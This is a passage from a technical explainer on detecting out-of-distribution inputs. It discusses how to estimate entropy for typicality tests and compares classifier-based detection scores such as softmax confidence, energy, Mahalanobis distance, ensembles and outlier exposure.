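- H(P, p̂), the cross-entropy of the model under P, is the average of −log p̂(x) over draws from P.

Suppose a model of the loaded die assigns a probability of 0.4 to a six instead of the true 0.5, and 0.12 to each other face instead of 0.1. The die's entropy is 1.50 nats, the model's entropy is 1.64 and the cross-entropy is 1.52.

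The cross-entropy is never below the entropy of P. For any x,

−log p̂(x) = −log p(x) + log [p(x)/p̂(x)]

and averaging both sides over draws from P gives

H(P, p̂) = H(P) + KL(P‖p̂)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise from using the wrong model. It is 0.02 nats for the die. It cannot be negative. Because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, the average of ln(p̂/p) over P is at most the average of p̂/p − 1, which is at most zero. The model's own entropy can be higher or lower than both the entropy of P and the cross-entropy.

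As a batch from P grows, its average surprise under the model converges to the cross-entropy, so the test should use the cross-entropy as its reference value. An observer who used the model's entropy instead would find long runs of the loaded die off by 0.12 nats and might conclude that someone had swapped the die. The average surprise of held-out inputs is an unbiased estimate of the cross-entropy. If surprise has a standard deviation of 40 nats across inputs, the average over 400 held-out inputs has a standard error of 2 nats.

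Estimating H(P) itself is much harder. A user needs this estimate to find out how much of the cross-entropy is due to model error, or to describe P without a fitted model.

### Training data and the model's own samples

An average over the training set tends to be lower than the cross-entropy, because training adjusted the model to make those inputs probable. For example, a model of the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions might be correct except for its centre, which it places at the mean of n training inputs. Those inputs lie closer to their own mean than to the true centre, so their expected surprise is 3,072/(2n) nats below H(P). New draws lie farther from that mean, and their expected surprise is above H(P) by the same amount. With 307 training inputs, each difference is about 5 nats, so the training average is about 10 nats below the cross-entropy.

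A deep network fits many more parameters than just a centre. Nalisnick and colleagues still use the training average to estimate the entropy because they assume the training set is large (above 25,000 inputs), but they acknowledge that the estimate's bias and variance are hard to characterise for deep models.

They also tried drawing samples from the model and averaging their negative log-likelihood, which requires no data. This did better than the training average in one comparison and the same or worse in the others. With a Glow model trained on images of clothing, the test flagged 69% of batches of 10 NotMNIST letters and 100% of batches of 25 when it used the training average, but no batches of either size when it used samples. With a Glow model trained on ImageNet, it flagged 78% of pairs of house-number images using the training average and 29% using samples.

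The researchers attribute the gap mostly to the wider spread of likelihoods among the model's samples, and expect better models to narrow the gap. Only the average over samples converges to the model's entropy, though they present both averages as estimates of it. Apart from overfitting, the training average estimates the cross-entropy, which the averages of familiar batches also approach. This seems a good reason to prefer the training average even if the model's entropy were known exactly.

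### Counting symbols

For discrete data, one can estimate H(P) without a neural network. The *plug-in estimator* puts the observed frequencies into the formula for entropy. If symbol i appears nᵢ times in n draws,

Ĥ = −Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) ln(nᵢ/n)

This is the training average for a model that has memorised the sample's frequencies, and it is too low for the same reason. Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, give the expansion of its expected value for K possible symbols:

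E[Ĥ] = H(P) − (K − 1)/(2n) + smaller terms

The *Miller–Madow correction* of 1955 adds (K̂ − 1)/(2n), where K̂ is the number of different symbols in the sample. For 100 throws of a die, the bias is about 0.025 nats, and the correction removes nearly all of it.

The correction removes very little of the bias when most symbols are rare. Suppose P is uniform over a million symbols, roughly the number of DNA sequences ten bases long, and a user has 10,000 draws. The true entropy is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. The plug-in estimate can be at most ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which it reaches when every draw is different. A typical sample has about 9,900 symbols that appear once and 50 that appear twice, so the correction adds 9,949/20,000, or 0.5 nats, and the estimate is still 4.1 nats too low.

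The formula fails even with the true K. Replacing K̂ with the true K, one million, adds 50 nats and gives an estimate of 59 nats. The expansion is useful only when there are many more draws than symbols.

A user can detect this failure by repeating the calculation on half of the draws. In this example, the plug-in estimate falls from 9.2 to 8.5, a drop of almost exactly ln 2, which means it is measuring the sample size.

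### The probability that the sample missed

The *Good–Turing estimator* estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the symbols missing from a sample. The estimate is the number of symbols that appear exactly once, divided by n. In the example it is 9,900/10,000, so about 99% of P is unseen.

This works because, if one draw is set aside, its symbol is new to the rest of the sample exactly when it appears only once in the full sample. The share of such draws therefore estimates how often the next draw will be new. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) reports that I. J. Good, who published the method in 1953, later forgot Turing's own simple justification for it.

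In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) calculate the bias of the Good–Turing estimate for uniform distributions. With a million symbols and 10,000 draws, the estimate is too high by about one part in a million on average. For other distributions, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also built a procedure that searches for a better formula for each sample. Its mean squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's, and it was more accurate in over 96% of runs with at least as many draws as symbols.

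The missing mass is also the false-alarm rate of a detector that flags every kind of input absent from the reference sample. In the earlier example with 200 familiar kinds and 100 draws, that rate is about 61%. The user could estimate it from the roughly 61 kinds that appear once, without knowing that there are 200 kinds in total.

The estimator assumes independent draws, so duplicates make it inaccurate. If a database stores each of the 10,000 draws twice, no symbol appears only once, and the estimated missing mass falls from 99% to zero. Repeat scans of the same patient could have a similar effect. *Just Wing It* (2024) develops an estimator for one kind of dependence, in which each item depends on the one before it.

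Even a small missing mass, the total probability of the symbols absent from a sample, can cause a large error in an entropy estimate. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (Bastos and Montalvão, 2025) simulates 1,000 draws from 1,000 symbols with very unequal probabilities. Only 141 symbols appeared, and the other 859 caused most of the plug-in estimator's bias even though they held less than 5% of the probability. The function −p ln p is infinitely steep at zero, so small errors in tiny probabilities add up to a large error in the entropy estimate.

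Their own estimator divides the symbols into three groups: those that never appeared, those that appeared one to three times, and the rest. If the groups have probabilities m₁, m₂ and m₃, and the entropies within them are H₁, H₂ and H₃, then

H(P) = −Σⱼ mⱼ ln mⱼ + Σⱼ mⱼHⱼ

A refinement of Good–Turing supplies the probabilities. A related method estimates the number of unseen symbols, and H₁ is the logarithm of that number, which assumes that all unseen symbols are equally likely. The estimator treats the rare group in the same way and applies Miller–Madow to the frequent one. In simulations with fewer draws than symbols, it did much better than Miller–Madow and about as well as the best older estimators. However, Bastos and Montalvão tuned the extrapolation to unseen symbols on a uniform distribution, so the good results on that distribution are weaker evidence. They also offer no error guarantee.

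An assumption about the unseen symbols can matter more than the choice of estimator. A user who knew that the symbols were equally likely, but not that there were a million of them, could estimate their number, K, from repeated draws. About n²/(2K) pairs of draws match, so 50 matching pairs among 10,000 draws give an estimate of one million. The number of matching pairs varies by about seven from sample to sample, so the estimated entropy, ln K, is within about 0.15 nats of the truth. The plug-in estimate from the same draws is 4.6 nats too low.

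### How many draws are enough

The entropy is a single number, so estimating it ought to take fewer draws than estimating all K probabilities. Dobrushin made this argument in 1958, and in 2004 Paninski proved that a sample much smaller than K can suffice, but he did not give a method. Valiant and Valiant then showed that the minimum number of draws grows like K/log K, whereas the plug-in estimator needs a number proportional to K.

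Wu and Yang's paper sharpened this result, as did Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*. Above the threshold, the best achievable mean squared error in the worst case is, up to constant factors,

(K/(n log K))² + (log K)²/n

The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. For the plug-in estimator, the first term is (K/n)² instead. Below the threshold, no estimator's worst-case error shrinks towards zero as K grows.

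No estimator of entropy can be unbiased, because n draws allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials of degree at most n in the probabilities, and entropy is not a polynomial. Both groups therefore replace −p ln p near zero with the polynomial that fits it best, and estimate each power of p without bias. For frequent symbols, where the curve is smooth, they use a corrected plug-in formula. The version by Jiao and colleagues does not require the user to know K. With n draws, it performs about as well as the plug-in estimator does with n ln n, so 10,000 draws give about the same accuracy as 92,000 would with the plug-in estimator.

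That is a real gain, but it is not enough for the million symbols, for which K/ln K is about 72,000. This figure is only a rough guide because the theory does not specify the constant factor.

Work in 2026 has mostly extended these results to other kinds of entropy. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation* (2026) closes the remaining gaps for the noninteger orders of Rényi entropy, a family that weights common and rare symbols differently. *Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) covers the min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely symbol. The paper shows that estimating it to a constant error takes on the order of K log K draws, not K/log K as previously claimed. For a million symbols, that is about 190 times as many draws as estimating ordinary entropy takes, ignoring constants.

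### Continuous measurements

Symbols in continuous data never repeat, so estimators use distances instead. The most common one dates from 1987 and is named after Kozachenko and Leonenko. Around each reference input Xᵢ it draws a ball that reaches to the k-th nearest other input. That ball should hold about k/n of the probability, and dividing by its volume Vᵢ gives an estimate of the density at Xᵢ. The entropy estimate is the average of minus the log-density, plus a small correction:

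ĥ = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(nVᵢ/k) + ln k − ψ(k)

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function close to the logarithm.

The method works well in one or two dimensions. Jiao, Gao and Han (2017) prove in *The Nearest Neighbor Information Estimator is Adaptively Near Minimax Rate-Optimal* that, for d-dimensional densities in a unit cube, the method's worst-case error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−s/(s+d)), up to a logarithmic factor, plus a term in 1/√n, where s measures the smoothness of the density and is at most 2. With s = 2, halving the first term takes 64 times as many inputs in ten dimensions and about 10⁴⁶³ times as many in 3,072 dimensions.

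A better estimator would help only a little. Han, Jiao and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal rates of entropy estimation over Lipschitz balls*, show that the best possible worst-case rate only replaces n with n ln n in the first term. The rate improves if the density stays above a fixed positive level throughout the cube, but images don't meet this condition because they leave nearly all of pixel space empty.

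Ho, Park and Oh (2025) show in *Nonparametric Estimation of Joint Entropy via Partitioned Sample-Spacing* that nearest-neighbour estimates of entropy can be badly wrong in only 14 dimensions. They took 14,980 measurements of brain activity from 14 channels, transformed the channels to make them as independent as possible, and computed the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. This difference cannot be negative, but the Kozachenko–Leonenko nearest-neighbour estimator gave −7.9 nats.

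Their alternative cuts each axis into equal segments and estimates the density within each occupied cell from the gaps between sorted values. It gave 1.4 nats for the brain recordings, which is at least possible, but nobody knows the true value. It also did better than nearest neighbours in simulations in up to 40 dimensions, but there the researchers chose the number of segments that minimised the error against the known answer. The method skips any input that is alone in its cell. With 12 segments per axis, as in the brain experiment, there are about 10¹⁵ cells, so the method depends on the data being concentrated in few of them.

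Another option is to assume a shape for P. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) describes the normal distribution and its relatives as the only non-trivial distributions whose entropy is feasible to compute in high dimensions. For a Gaussian with covariance Σ it is

H = ½ ln[(2πe)^d det Σ]

The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same covariance, so the Gaussian entropy formula with the true Σ gives an upper limit on the entropy of any P. But with 1,000 images of 3,072 values each, the sample covariance has a determinant of zero, so the formula gives minus infinity.

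*TENDE* (2025) starts from a Gaussian too but does not assume that P is one. It uses a diffusion model to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to a Gaussian φ with variance σ² in every direction, and then recovers the entropy from

H(P) = (d/2) ln(2πσ²) + E‖x‖²/(2σ²) − KL(P‖φ)

The first two terms are easy to obtain, so nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the divergence. Any error in that estimate carries over in full to the estimate of the reference entropy.

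### Why a sample cannot prove that entropy is high

A cautious user might settle for limits on the entropy. An upper limit is easy to get. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, note that any model's cross-entropy is one, and that held-out data measure it well. If the surprise always lies between 0 and F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over N held-out draws is within

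F · √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

of the cross-entropy, whatever P is.

In the million-symbol example, a model could mix the observed frequencies in equal parts with a uniform distribution over all million symbols. The surprise under this model never exceeds 14.5 nats and also averages about 14.5 on new draws. With 10,000 held-out draws, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.2 nats, so the user can conclude that the entropy, which is actually 13.8 nats, is at most about 14.7.

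There is no comparable lower limit. McAllester and Stratos consider any rule that turns the symbol counts from N draws into a lower bound and is right with probability at least 1 − δ for every possible P. They prove that for N ≥ 50 and any k ≥ 2, the bound is at most

ln(2kN²)

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k. With 10,000 draws and k = 100, this ceiling is 23.7 nats. A hundred times as many draws raise it by only 9.2.

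The proof alters P by keeping its kN² most probable symbols as they are and spreading the remaining probability evenly over kN² others. The altered distribution has at most 2kN² symbols, so its entropy cannot exceed ln(2kN²). Under either distribution, the symbols in the tail are so rare that N draws almost never contain the same one twice, so the pattern of counts looks the same. A lower bound on entropy that holds for the altered distribution must therefore also stay low for P.

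The ceiling is far below the entropies relevant to images. The Glow model of CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on held-out images, or about 7,400 nats per image. Guaranteeing a lower bound of that size would require about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ images.

The true entropy could be much lower than 7,400 nats without anyone noticing. The output of a pseudo-random number generator with a 64-bit seed has an entropy of at most about 44 nats, however long it is, but an ordinary model cannot predict its digits better than chance. McAllester and Stratos likewise say that one cannot rule out a model that would dramatically reduce the cross-entropy. A user can show that a density model is poor by finding a better one, but cannot certify from samples alone that a model is close to P.

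Estimators without guarantees can still be accurate. In one experiment, the true difference between two entropies was 106.3 nats. A popular method that maximises a lower bound reached only 4.85, the natural logarithm of its batch size of 128. Subtracting two fitted cross-entropies gave 104.2, and the result was nearly the same when the researchers deliberately fitted the wrong family of distributions. Such a difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because each cross-entropy may be too high by a different amount.

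### What an error of ten nats does to the test

Suppose surprise has a standard deviation of 40 nats across familiar inputs, close to the value for the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, and the reference value is wrong by 10 nats. Fitting the centre to 307 inputs and averaging over those same inputs produces an error of this size. The user wants a false-alarm rate of 1% and sets the threshold at 2.58 standard errors of the batch average, which would be correct if the reference were. With Z a standard normal variable, the actual rate is

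Pr(|Z + 10√M/40| > 2.58)

| Batch size M | Standard error of the batch average (nats) | Threshold (nats) | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 103 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 12.6 | 33 | 3.8% |
| 25 | 8 | 21 | 9% |
| 100 | 4 | 10.3 | 47% |
| 400 | 2 | 5.2 | 99% |

The error in the entropy estimate hardly matters for single inputs. For batches of M = 100, it is almost as large as the threshold, so the test wrongly flags nearly half of all in-distribution batches. Larger batches should make the test more powerful, but this error makes the test useless for them.

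The procedure of Nalisnick and colleagues avoids these false alarms because it sets the threshold using the deviations of held-out batches from the same faulty reference, but it misses foreign batches instead. If the reference is 10 nats too low, the threshold for batches of 100 rises from 10.3 to 19.3 nats, and the test accepts any average from 29.3 nats below the true value to 9.3 above it. If a foreign batch has an expected average 20 nats below that of familiar data, with the same spread, the test would detect it 99% of the time with the correct reference but only 1% of the time with the faulty one.

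Overfitting makes the training average too low, so the test becomes more tolerant of inputs with unusually low surprise, such as the smooth, simple images it was meant to catch.

Both problems are easy to detect with held-out inputs that were not used to fit the model or set the reference. The first step is to compare the average surprise of training inputs, held-out inputs and samples from the model. A gap between training and held-out inputs indicates overfitting, and a gap between held-out inputs and samples indicates that the model's entropy would be a poor reference. The next step is to examine the deviations of held-out batches before taking absolute values. These deviations should centre on zero, but a faulty reference shifts them in one direction. This check works even when the threshold compensates for the error and the false-alarm rate looks normal. If the threshold comes from a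 formula, a false-alarm rate that rises with batch size is another warning sign.

The simplest remedy is to use the held-out average as the reference. This average also has sampling error, which shrinks as the number of held-out inputs grows. If the reference is off by half the batch average's standard error, the false-alarm rate doubles from 1% to 2%. To keep the reference's standard error at or below that level, the held-out set must be at least four times the size of a batch, or 400 inputs for batches of 100. A two-sample t-test accounts for this sampling error, but not for bias from overfitting.

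None of these checks can detect an unrepresentative reference sample. If a hospital's past scans omit children, the scans it holds out will omit them too, and the two averages will agree but differ from the cross-entropy under P.

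## Scores taken from a classifier: confidence, features and uncertainty

A classifier can supply a score without a density model or an entropy estimate. It first turns an input x into a list of numbers, the features z. Its last layer then turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) into probabilities:

p(k given x) = exp f_k(x) / Σⱼ exp f_j(x)

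Some scores need only a finished classifier, while others require changes to its training. Lu and colleagues use this as a main division in their survey. Anyone without the training data has to work with the finished classifier.

### Confidence and energy

The simplest score is the classifier's lack of confidence in its answer:

S(x) = −maxₖ p(k given x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the *maximum softmax probability* as a baseline. They found that classifiers tend to be less confident about OOD inputs and inputs they get wrong than about inputs they get right. The score separated CIFAR-10 from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, but with a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text, it detected words from blogs with an AUROC of only 0.61.

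A classifier's probabilities are misleading if taken literally. A classifier of handwritten digits was on average 91% confident about random noise. Its confidence still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

The softmax function also discards information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A cat-and-dog classifier is 99.3% confident if its logits are 8 and 3, and equally confident if they are 3 and −2. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the overall level by using the *energy score*:

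E(x) = −log Σₖ exp f_k(x)

An input with logits of 8 and 3 has an energy of −8.0, while one with logits of 3 and −2 has an energy of −3.0, so the second ranks as less familiar. The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two partly cancel in the confidence score. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number received confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

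Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities. The training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it cannot determine the energy by itself. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so that energy tracks the density of P. Low energy on familiar inputs is better understood as an empirical finding about trained networks than as a guarantee of the theory.

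It often holds. Across six collections of OOD images, the energy score lowered the average miss rate of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51% to 33%. Here and below, the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so flagging at random would miss 95%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell for house numbers and for photographs of textures.

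Both scores need a reference sample only to set the threshold. *TriScore* (2026) points out that a classifier may give some classes larger logits regardless of the input, and subtracts the average logits of in-distribution inputs before computing the energy. With that correction, the score itself depends on the reference sample.

### Distances between features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features lie from those of each class. They assume that the features of class c follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and a covariance Σ that all classes share. Under this assumption, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, with logits that are linear in the features, as in a network's last layer. Other feature distributions can produce the same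 probabilities, so the softmax form is a reason to try the Gaussian assumption but does not show that it holds.

They estimate the means and the covariance from labelled training inputs. The score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class mean:

S(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse covariance rescales distance in each direction by the features' standard deviation in that direction. Suppose cat features have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, with no correlation. An input three units from the mean then has a squared distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 36 if it lies in the second.

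For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on images of house numbers as out-of-distribution data, this raised the AUROC from 0.899 with softmax confidence to 0.939. Adding features from earlier layers and slightly altering each input raised it to 0.991, but the researchers tuned these additions on a validation set that included 1,000 house-number images.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that features failed a statistical test for being Gaussian, so they dropped the assumption. Their detector scales every feature list to length one and scores an input by the distance to its k-th nearest reference input:

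S(x) = ‖ z/‖z‖ − z₍ₖ₎ ‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is that neighbour's scaled feature list. The scaling matters because familiar inputs tend to have longer feature lists than foreign ones, which can put large distances between them. On one network it lowered the average miss rate by 61 percentage points.

Mahalanobis distance, which assumes Gaussian features, did badly on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, missing 87% of OOD images. Nearest-neighbour distance missed 55%. Energy missed 58% but had a slightly higher AUROC than nearest-neighbour distance (0.862 against 0.844). Sun and colleagues also prove that their nearest-neighbour detector matches the best possible rule, but the proof assumes that Q is spread evenly over the regions where P has low density.

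A random 1% of the ImageNet training images, about ten per class, worked as well as all of them, with a miss rate of 54%. This suggests that a small reference sample can be enough if it is a fair sample of P, as a random 1% is.

| Score | What the user needs from the model | Reference inputs needed to compute the score |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Output probabilities | None |
| Energy | Logits | None |
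| Mahalanobis distance | Features | Labelled, and enough of them to estimate a covariance |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Features | Unlabelled |
| Disagreement between several networks | Networks trained separately | The labelled training set |

All five need in-distribution inputs to set the threshold.

### Disagreement between models

Another way to use classifiers is to check whether different models that fit the training data well agree about a new input. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which model is right, and it shrinks with more training data. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from the data itself, such as when a photograph is too blurry to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

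Bayesian methods represent epistemic uncertainty with a probability distribution over the network's weights θ. They start from a prior, update it on the training data to get a posterior, and average the predictions over the posterior. The exact calculation is infeasible for neural networks, so all practical versions approximate it.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, propose a simpler method. They train several networks, five by default, on the same data, giving each different random starting weights and a different data order, and average the predicted probabilities. Training each network on its own random resample of the data made results worse, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct inputs. They also warn that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to be robust when the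 inputs shift.

The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

H(average of p_θ) = average of H(p_θ) + I(Y; θ)

Here H is the entropy of the predicted label, not the entropy of P. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The second is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the label Y and the weights, which measures how much the models disagree.

For example, two networks might both give a blurred animal a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog. The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives an aeroplane a 99% chance of being a cat and the other gives it a 99% chance of being a dog, the average prediction and the total uncertainty are the same as before. But each network's own entropy is only 0.06, so the epistemic part is 0.64 after rounding. A detector that uses the epistemic part flags the aeroplane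 and accepts the blurred animal.

Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is about the label, not about where the input came from. As in-distribution data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on one set of weights and epistemic uncertainty goes to zero, even though out-of-distribution inputs still exist. They showed this by fitting a Bayesian last layer on the features of a trained network, for the classes aeroplane, dog and truck. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network with no epistemic uncertainty.

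The objection is strongest for models like that last layer, where enough data determine all the weights. In a deep network, many settings of the weights may fit P equally well but behave differently elsewhere, so an ensemble could keep disagreeing about foreign inputs however much data it had. But this disagreement isn't guaranteed. If all five networks have learnt that pointed ears mean "cat", they may all classify an aeroplane with pointed wings as a cat.

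### What a classifier has no reason to learn

This objection is part of a broader argument by Li and colleagues that it is a mistake in principle to use a classifier trained only on familiar classes as a detector. A cat-and-dog classifier is trained to find features that separate cats from dogs, not features that separate both from aeroplanes, so an aeroplane can end up with the features of an ordinary dog. Distance scores measure how unusual the features are and confidence scores measure how certain the label is, but neither measures whether the input came from P.

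One experiment used a network trained on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. Dogs were the foreign class. Their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, the researchers trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on features of both familiar and foreign inputs. They call the gap between its AUROC and 1 the irreducible error, since a detector cannot separate inputs whose features are indistinguishable. With features from four ImageNet networks, the oracle still made errors on the harder foreign datasets.

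A linear oracle estimates the limit but does not prove it. If foreign features surround a familiar cluster on every side, no linear rule separates them, but distance from the cluster's centre does. The estimate would be exact only if the oracle could learn any rule.

Real detectors do much worse than the oracle because they have no information about which features matter. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that worked best for a given out-of-distribution dataset, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But on one network, the combinations that helped most with unfamiliar object classes made Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs. The best measure of distance therefore depends on Q, as the likelihood ratio does.

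Confidence scores can flag familiar images as OOD and also miss images that are OOD. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier was also as confident about photographs of striped textures as it was about familiar images. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, softmax confidence missed 66.5% of OOD images on average, and energy, the largest logit and the entropy of the prediction each missed over 60%.

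Adding a confidence score to a distance score helped with textures but did not clearly help on the other collections. Confidence scores also failed on text. With a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, they missed at least 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, no better than flagging at random. These pairs pose the same task in a different kind of text, so the model may well have classified many of them correctly, and failing to flag those would do no harm.

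In *MOOD* (2026), which covers predictions about materials, every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance over 264 settings, and supervised probes averaged only about 0.54. Some recorded failures, though, come from flaws in the benchmark. In one benchmark described in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), the "OOD" set contained a class from the training data, and removing that class raised an AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

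Li and colleagues show convincingly that classifier scores are not guaranteed to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The scores can still work well, as the AUROC of 0.95 on scenes shows. A classifier with many varied classes has to learn many features, some of which happen to distinguish out-of-distribution inputs. The risk of failure is greatest when there are few classes, and software that only decides whether a scan shows a brain bleed is closer to the cat-and-dog classifier than to one trained on ImageNet.

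### Training on outliers

If a classifier has no reason to learn what foreign inputs look like, its developer can supply one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a set of unrelated inputs, the outliers, to the training data. The classifier minimises

E_P[−log p(y given x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k given x′)]

where y is the correct label of a familiar input x, x′ is an outlier and λ sets the balance. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives all K classes equal probability, so it trains the classifier to be unsure about outliers.

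For CIFAR-10, the outliers were small photographs from the web. With the detector set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, the false-alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, and the average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978. Detection also improved for some inputs that did not resemble the outliers. For example, a house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. Familiar images with added noise did not work as outliers because the network memorised the noise pattern.

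Liu and colleagues instead train the energy to be low on familiar inputs and high on outliers. Their method had an average miss rate of 3.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that such training amounts to separating P from the outliers, so its success depends on how well the outliers represent Q. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that fully representative outliers are hard to find.

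The same limit applies if the developer adds an explicit class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) separates out the part of a reported detection gain that remains when the foreign dataset is changed.

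Outlier exposure can also harm the classifier. In a test by Li and colleagues, it helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect most new classes, though not handwritten digits. But the classifier's accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions (covariate shift) fell by more than 10%, and so did its ordinary accuracy, by an unstated amount. A photograph of a cat from another collection may look somewhat like an outlier, so training the network to give outliers low confidence can also lower its confidence on that cat. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen λ so that ordinary accuracy hardly changed, but this check would not reveal a loss under covariate shift.

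Outlier exposure is of little use to someone who knows P only partly. It requires retraining the classifier and removing familiar inputs from the outliers, as Hendrycks and colleagues did by deleting every CIFAR image from their web collection. A user who does not know what the supplier trained on can't remove those inputs, and may teach the classifier to be unsure about inputs that belong to P.

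### Larger networks, pretrained on more data

A more hopeful reply to the cat-and-dog argument is to take the features from a different network. A network pretrained on an enormous and varied collection has learnt to represent aeroplanes as well as cats and dogs. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested this with 59 combinations of network and task. They left the pretrained networks unchanged and used no class labels. Their simpler detector fits a single Gaussian to the features of all the reference inputs:

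S(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ and Σ are the overall mean and covariance, and the small added term λI makes the matrix safe to invert. The table gives its AUROCs with three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. NINCO, like SSB-Hard, contains foreign images that are hard to tell from ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Reference inputs | Foreign inputs | Small | Base | Large |
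|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-Hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

The first row is striking because density models of pixels scored little better than chance on the same pair. A second detector trains a small diffusion model on the features and uses the same ratio of gradient to curvature as typicality tests. The choice of detector mattered less as the networks grew. On the two ImageNet-200 tasks, the gap between the detectors' average AUROCs shrank from 0.093 with the small network to 0.005 with the large one.

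The results for language were less consistent. In detecting requests that a virtual assistant was not built to handle, the single-Gaussian detector's AUROC rose from 0.856 with features from the smallest Qwen3 language model to 0.903 with the largest, compared with 0.791 for BERT, a much older model. On a task where the foreign inputs came from other collections of text, BERT did slightly better than the largest Qwen3 model (0.965 against 0.951).

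These results weaken the argument by Li and colleagues more in practice than in principle. They mainly criticize networks trained only on the familiar classes, and they agree that broad pretraining helps, though they found that its benefits come slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% when separating ImageNet from images of other classes, and every practical detector did worse. In the results of Barkley and colleagues, an AUROC of 0.865 still means that about one pair in seven is ranked in the wrong order. More accurate classifiers are also not always better at detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), average detection performance first rose and then fell as the classifiers became more accurate.

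Pretraining may also make benchmarks too easy. Li and colleagues saw a sudden jump in AUROC for networks whose pretraining data included the collection that the "foreign" test images came from. Such a network has already learnt about those classes, and may do less well on classes that were also missing from its pretraining data.

These detectors still compare inputs with the user's own sample, not the supplier's training data. If a hospital used its past scans as the reference sample, better features would only make the detector more sensitive to differences from those scans, including differences that the supplier's training data covered well.

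### When the means and covariances come from the wrong sample

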